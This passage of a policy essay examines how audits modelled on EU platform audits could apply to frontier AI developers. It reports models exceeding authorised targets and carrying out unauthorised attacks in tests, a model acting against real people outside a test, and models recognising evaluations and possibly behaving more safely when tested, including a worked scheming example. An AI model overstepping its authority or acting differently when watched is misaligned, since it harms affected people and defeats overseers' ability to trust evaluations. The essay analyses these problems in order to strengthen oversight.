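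In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues for a similar model for AI, in which company frameworks would evolve into "widely mandated safety bars" that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Brundage and colleagues describe another proposal, in which governments would set the acceptable level of risk and private bodies would work out how to meet it.

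Whoever writes a shared standard would have to decide what chance of catastrophe is reasonable. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, raised this question as an objection to an Illinois bill, asking legislators whether 0.1 per cent would be reasonable, or 0.01 per cent. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers may learn to satisfy a rigid standard without becoming safer, while a loose one lets them shop for a lenient auditor. They suggest keeping the goals fixed and letting auditors update the tests.

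### Several models between audits

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5, which reports the model's test results, on 9 June 2026 (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)). It then released Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. With Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that makes at least seven models between February and November, or about one every six or seven weeks. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of roughly 110 days between major releases. At Anthropic's pace, a yearly audit would cover about eight models, and newer ones might be in use by the time anyone read the report.

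New evidence can also make an opinion out of date. In early 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. By the release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic had raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models to "low" from "very low", citing the incidents in cybersecurity tests. The models had changed too, so this doesn't prove METR wrong. But anyone still relying on METR's opinion in the autumn would have been more confident that the risk was very low than Anthropic was.

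Not everything in the company changes this fast. Gomez and colleagues expect conclusions about a model to go out of date soonest, because people find new ways around its safeguards. Conclusions about access controls and monitoring last longer, and those about who can stop a release last longest. A yearly audit could therefore still work for a developer's governance, while Brundage and colleagues would add two other kinds of review:

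- A training run, a new release or a serious incident would trigger a review of whether staff applied the right controls.
- Automated monitoring would run continuously and alert the auditor if the deployed system no longer matched the one they had approved.

Each opinion would name the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the model. If any of these changed materially, the opinion would lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditor had done another review. Information security and aviation already use versions of this rule. But there is no agreement on how big a change in an AI model should count as material, and if every small update counted, the auditor would never finish reviewing.

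Full reviews at every release would also be hard to schedule. By Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate, eight reviews a year at their lowest assurance level would cost $2.4 million to $4.8 million. A large developer could afford that, but each review would take several weeks to a few months, often longer than the gap between releases. Reviews triggered by a release would probably have to focus on what had changed. Even government testers often have little time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days.

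### Tests that the model may recognise

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. An auditor could re-run the test and confirm both figures. Yet in AISI's pre-release simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol. The tests differed, so both sets of results may be accurate. An auditor could not determine from either set how often Astra would exceed its authority in real work.

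One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts from 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions, and asked which kind each was. If you picked one test and one real transcript at random, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did best. The models were asked to make this judgement, so the study doesn't show how often they make it unprompted.

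AISI measured both in its tests of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published in the model's system card:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated, without prompting | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Identified a single test as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

An auditor who only counted Opus 4.6's remarks about being tested would think the problem had shrunk, although the model was better at spotting tests than earlier models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that the AI conducting the test can return to an earlier point and try again, and often does so when the tested model refuses or shows that it recognises the test. The reported rate of such remarks therefore also depends on how researchers treat the abandoned attempts, so the auditor would need to see those too.

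The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside Opus 4.6 that it associated with the model being tested. The model then cooperated modestly more with harmful instructions and misuse, but the effects on other evaluations were limited. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 may be less safe in real use than in tests. Another possibility it gives is that the model recognises misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, and would also do this with real users.

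*SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 per cent when it didn't. But the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests, and the model might have refused those anyway. *SayDo* found no mention of testing in Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when other researchers adjusted test awareness directly, the size and direction of the effect varied between models. An auditor therefore can't correct every model's scores in the same way.

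Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, work out how this affects a safety claim. They subtract the rate of a behaviour in realistic use from its rate in tests. Suppose a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests and the developer's limit is 10 per cent. If recognising tests lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25 per cent, so the model passes the test but is far over the limit. Repeating the same test won't reveal the gap.

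If a model breaks into a computer during a test, the auditor can still say that it is able to do so. A claim about how often it would do so in real use is weaker, and a claim that it stays below a limit may be false. Developers usually need these less reliable claims because they want to show that a dangerous behaviour is rare.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that auditors repeat the task in a setting that resembles ordinary use, then remove possible clues one at a time to see which ones change the result. This requires only ordinary access to the model. An auditor who can't build a realistic version, as may happen with an elaborate scenario about deception, should treat the claim as unresolved.

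Apollo Research received two early versions of Opus 4.6 in January 2026 but gave no formal assessment. It saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested, and Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much without substantial further experiments. Apollo stated that its work "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model, much like an auditor's disclaimer of opinion. AISI reported its results with a warning about the same problem, while METR was willing to reach a conclusion. The reviewers disagreed about whether to reach a conclusion from doubtful evidence, as did the DSA auditors of platforms under investigation.

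### Models used only inside the company

The DSA's audit rules apply to a service because of its users in the EU, and a model that only the developer's staff can use has no public users. Even for a public product, it can be unclear how much the rules cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU search users are only part of its user base, and how far OpenAI's duties extend to the chat function is still unsettled.

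Internal models can still cause harm outside the company, for instance if an AI agent writing code gets into another organisation's network. Most outsiders may know little about a restricted model. For example, Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 publicly, so independent benchmarkers couldn't evaluate it, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out. AISI did have access, and its July incident showed that the model could act against real people outside a test.

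AI laws cover unreleased systems better than the DSA does. An Illinois auditor, for example, can check whether a developer sent the state its summaries of internal risks. But the Illinois audit requirement depends on a developer's revenue as well as its training compute. A company with no sales and no corporate parent would not reach the $500 million revenue threshold, however capable its model. Brundage and colleagues mention one developer, Safe Superintelligence Inc., that may not prioritise releasing products. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including systems it never releases.

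### Few qualified people, many of them with ties

The accounting firms that audit platforms know how to test controls, but several declined to give any assurance on the algorithms. AI evaluators know more about models but have less experience auditing companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining the two under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole report.

Many people who know enough to audit a frontier developer have worked for one or own shares in one. Brundage, for example, worked on policy at OpenAI before founding AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Excluding everyone with such ties could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit, and let others on the team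 hold shares if they disclose them. People who recently left the company could do narrow technical work under someone else's direction.

A small market also makes auditors dependent on their clients. In other industries, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees may count as a threat to the firm's independence. A specialist that audited only five frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would get 20 per cent of its income from each client. The law firm Akerman expects the Illinois law to cover perhaps a dozen companies. If one auditor served them all for equal fees, each would supply about 8 per cent of its income, but the whole industry would then depend on that auditor's judgement.

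The government could do the audits instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private market. AISI shows that a government body can attract capable evaluators, though auditing a company's procedures is a different job from testing its models.

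Independent researchers can repeat many platform tests with their own accounts, but some AI safety tests contain information too dangerous to share, and this secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. A public model can also behave differently from the one the developer assessed. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, its safeguards sent about 8 per cent of the tasks to the older Opus 4.8. The score was accurate for the product, but it partly measured Opus 4.8.

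### When a "positive" is wrong

Suppose auditors examine 12 developers a year and accept a 5 per cent chance of a wrong conclusion about each. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong conclusion in a given year is 46 per cent (1 − 0.95¹²), which would be hard to accept for a safeguard against biological weapons. A developer can't recall a model once its weights are public, whereas a platform can correct a bad setting after a failed audit, although some of the harm to its users may also be permanent.

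The harm a wrong audit opinion does depends on how people use it. The Illinois audit doesn't authorise a release and will usually come after it, so a mistaken "substantially complied" wouldn't itself put a dangerous model on the market, though it could make officials less likely to investigate. If auditors enforced mandatory safety bars, as Pachocki suggests, a wrong "positive" could let a developer go ahead with a model that should have waited. The auditor would then need much stronger evidence than a review of procedures provides.

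A wrongly negative audit could also do harm by delaying a safe and useful model. Auditors may fear that a developer will sue them over a critical report. Brundage and colleagues warn that this fear could lead auditors to avoid the riskiest systems, and propose legal protection for those who follow good practice.

### What the platform model offers

Without a legal right of access, an evaluator sees only what the developer agrees to show, as METR did in its reviews of Anthropic. DSA auditors have that right, and when X failed to supply documents, FTI could report the failure. The Illinois right of access is narrower than the DSA's but still stronger than access that depends on the developer's consent.

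Regular audits also create a record, which is how readers can tell that EY had to repeat its recommendation about YouTube's risk ratings. A similar record for AI could show whether a developer had raised the threshold for a dangerous capability just as its models approached it. Comparisons between audits would work best if the auditors kept their criteria stable and listed every change to the framework.

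Platforms audited under the DSA must also respond to their auditor's recommendations. X refused several, but the public can now judge its reasons. Illinois audit reports must include recommendations too, though Akerman lists no duty for the developer to respond to them. Adding that duty would be an easy improvement.

The clearest benefit of platform audits so far is that platforms document their risk assessments better. A frontier developer expecting an audit would have a reason to keep model versions, survey forms and failed test runs. A later investigator might need these records even if the first auditor never looked at them.

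### Is a process audit worth having?

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights thinks the platform audit model would work for frontier AI. It calls the Illinois law "real, if modest, accountability" and expects the law to push the industry to develop auditors and methods. The center sees the process audit as a start, and wants other states to set substantive standards for safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI backed the law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further and proposes that at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of each developer's evaluations and risk reports. Both companies already work with outside evaluators, so a mandatory audit might cost them less than some rivals.

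NetChoice argues that an audit without agreed standards "becomes theater", giving the appearance of accountability without a real ability to judge compliance. According to Akerman, the Computer and Communications Industry Association made a similar complaint, calling the requirement "process for process's sake". It wanted Illinois to study, as Virginia and Connecticut had done, whether such audits were feasible before requiring them. Both groups represent technology companies, which have an interest in avoiding the cost of audits.

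NetChoice objected that auditors couldn't judge compliance with a ban on models posing "unreasonable catastrophic risk", but the Act as signed contains no such ban. It still contains other vague terms, including "meaningful human oversight", but an auditor can check whether a promised test took place without deciding what those terms mean.

Supporters of audits worry about false confidence too. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* says that overlapping audits can catch risks that a single check would miss, but it also lists "false confidence or safety washing" among the dangers. YouTube's plain "positive" on mitigation is an example of this danger, because EY had no evidence that the new measures worked.

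It is less clear that platform audits have made anyone careless. Most services received negative overall opinions, and the Commission fined X over its advertising archive after X's auditor, FTI, had passed the archive. A regulator with its own investigators can disagree with an auditor. Illinois officials may receive only the redacted report, which would make them more dependent on the auditor's wording.

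That favours keeping the process audit but limiting what it can claim. An auditor who writes "the developer ran the tests it promised on these three model versions" is less likely to falsely reassure readers than one who writes only that the developer "substantially complied". Companies should also get little in return for passing. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad protection from lawsuits in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone else worse off, because people harmed by a model would lose a legal remedy even though the audit had not shown the model was safe.
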